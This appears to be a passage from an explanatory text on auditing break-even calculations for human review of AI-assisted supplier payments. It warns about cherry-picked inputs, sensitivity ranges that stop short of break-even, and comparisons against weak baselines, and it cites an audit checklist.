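The organization should measure any input that could plausibly cross its break-even value. For the company's supplier payments, these are *p*, *L* and *d*. For changes of bank details, a rough estimate of *L* is enough. The measurement also has to match the decision. Lonkar notes that well-calibrated scores for each fragment of text don't give a well-calibrated probability for a whole document. Similarly, an error rate per model response can't be used as the error rate per payment, and a catch rate from another company's staff is only a starting guess.

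A manager can easily choose inputs to this calculation that support a decision already made. One who wants to stop reviewing payments could choose 0.4% for *p*, $1,600 for *L* and 50% for *d*, and report a loss of $0.40 per review, while one who wants to keep the reviewers could choose 0.6%, $2,400 and 70%, and report a gain of $6.48. All six figures are defensible. An outsider should be suspicious if every uncertain input favors the same decision, and should ask for the result when they all favor the opposite one.

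Another warning sign is a range that stops just short of the break-even value. Testing *d* only from 40% to 80% would suggest that payment reviews are always worthwhile, but extending the range down to 14% shows that they may not be.

A review rule can also look more useful than it is when it is compared with a weak alternative. The rule that Yu and colleagues trained led to 78% less loss than acting on the river model's ordinary predictions, but only about 5% less than having the model issue warnings at a lower probability of warm water, without reviewers. Yu and colleagues published both figures, but a company selling review software might report only the first.

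Lo Piano and colleagues offer a seven-point checklist for auditing models. The points include looking for unstated assumptions, looking for uncertainty that the modeller has understated or exaggerated, and checking whether the model leaves out the concerns of people who stand to lose, such as customers who were refunded too little.

If the threshold was in use before anyone estimated the inputs, an outsider should also ask for earlier versions of the calculation and check which figures changed between them.
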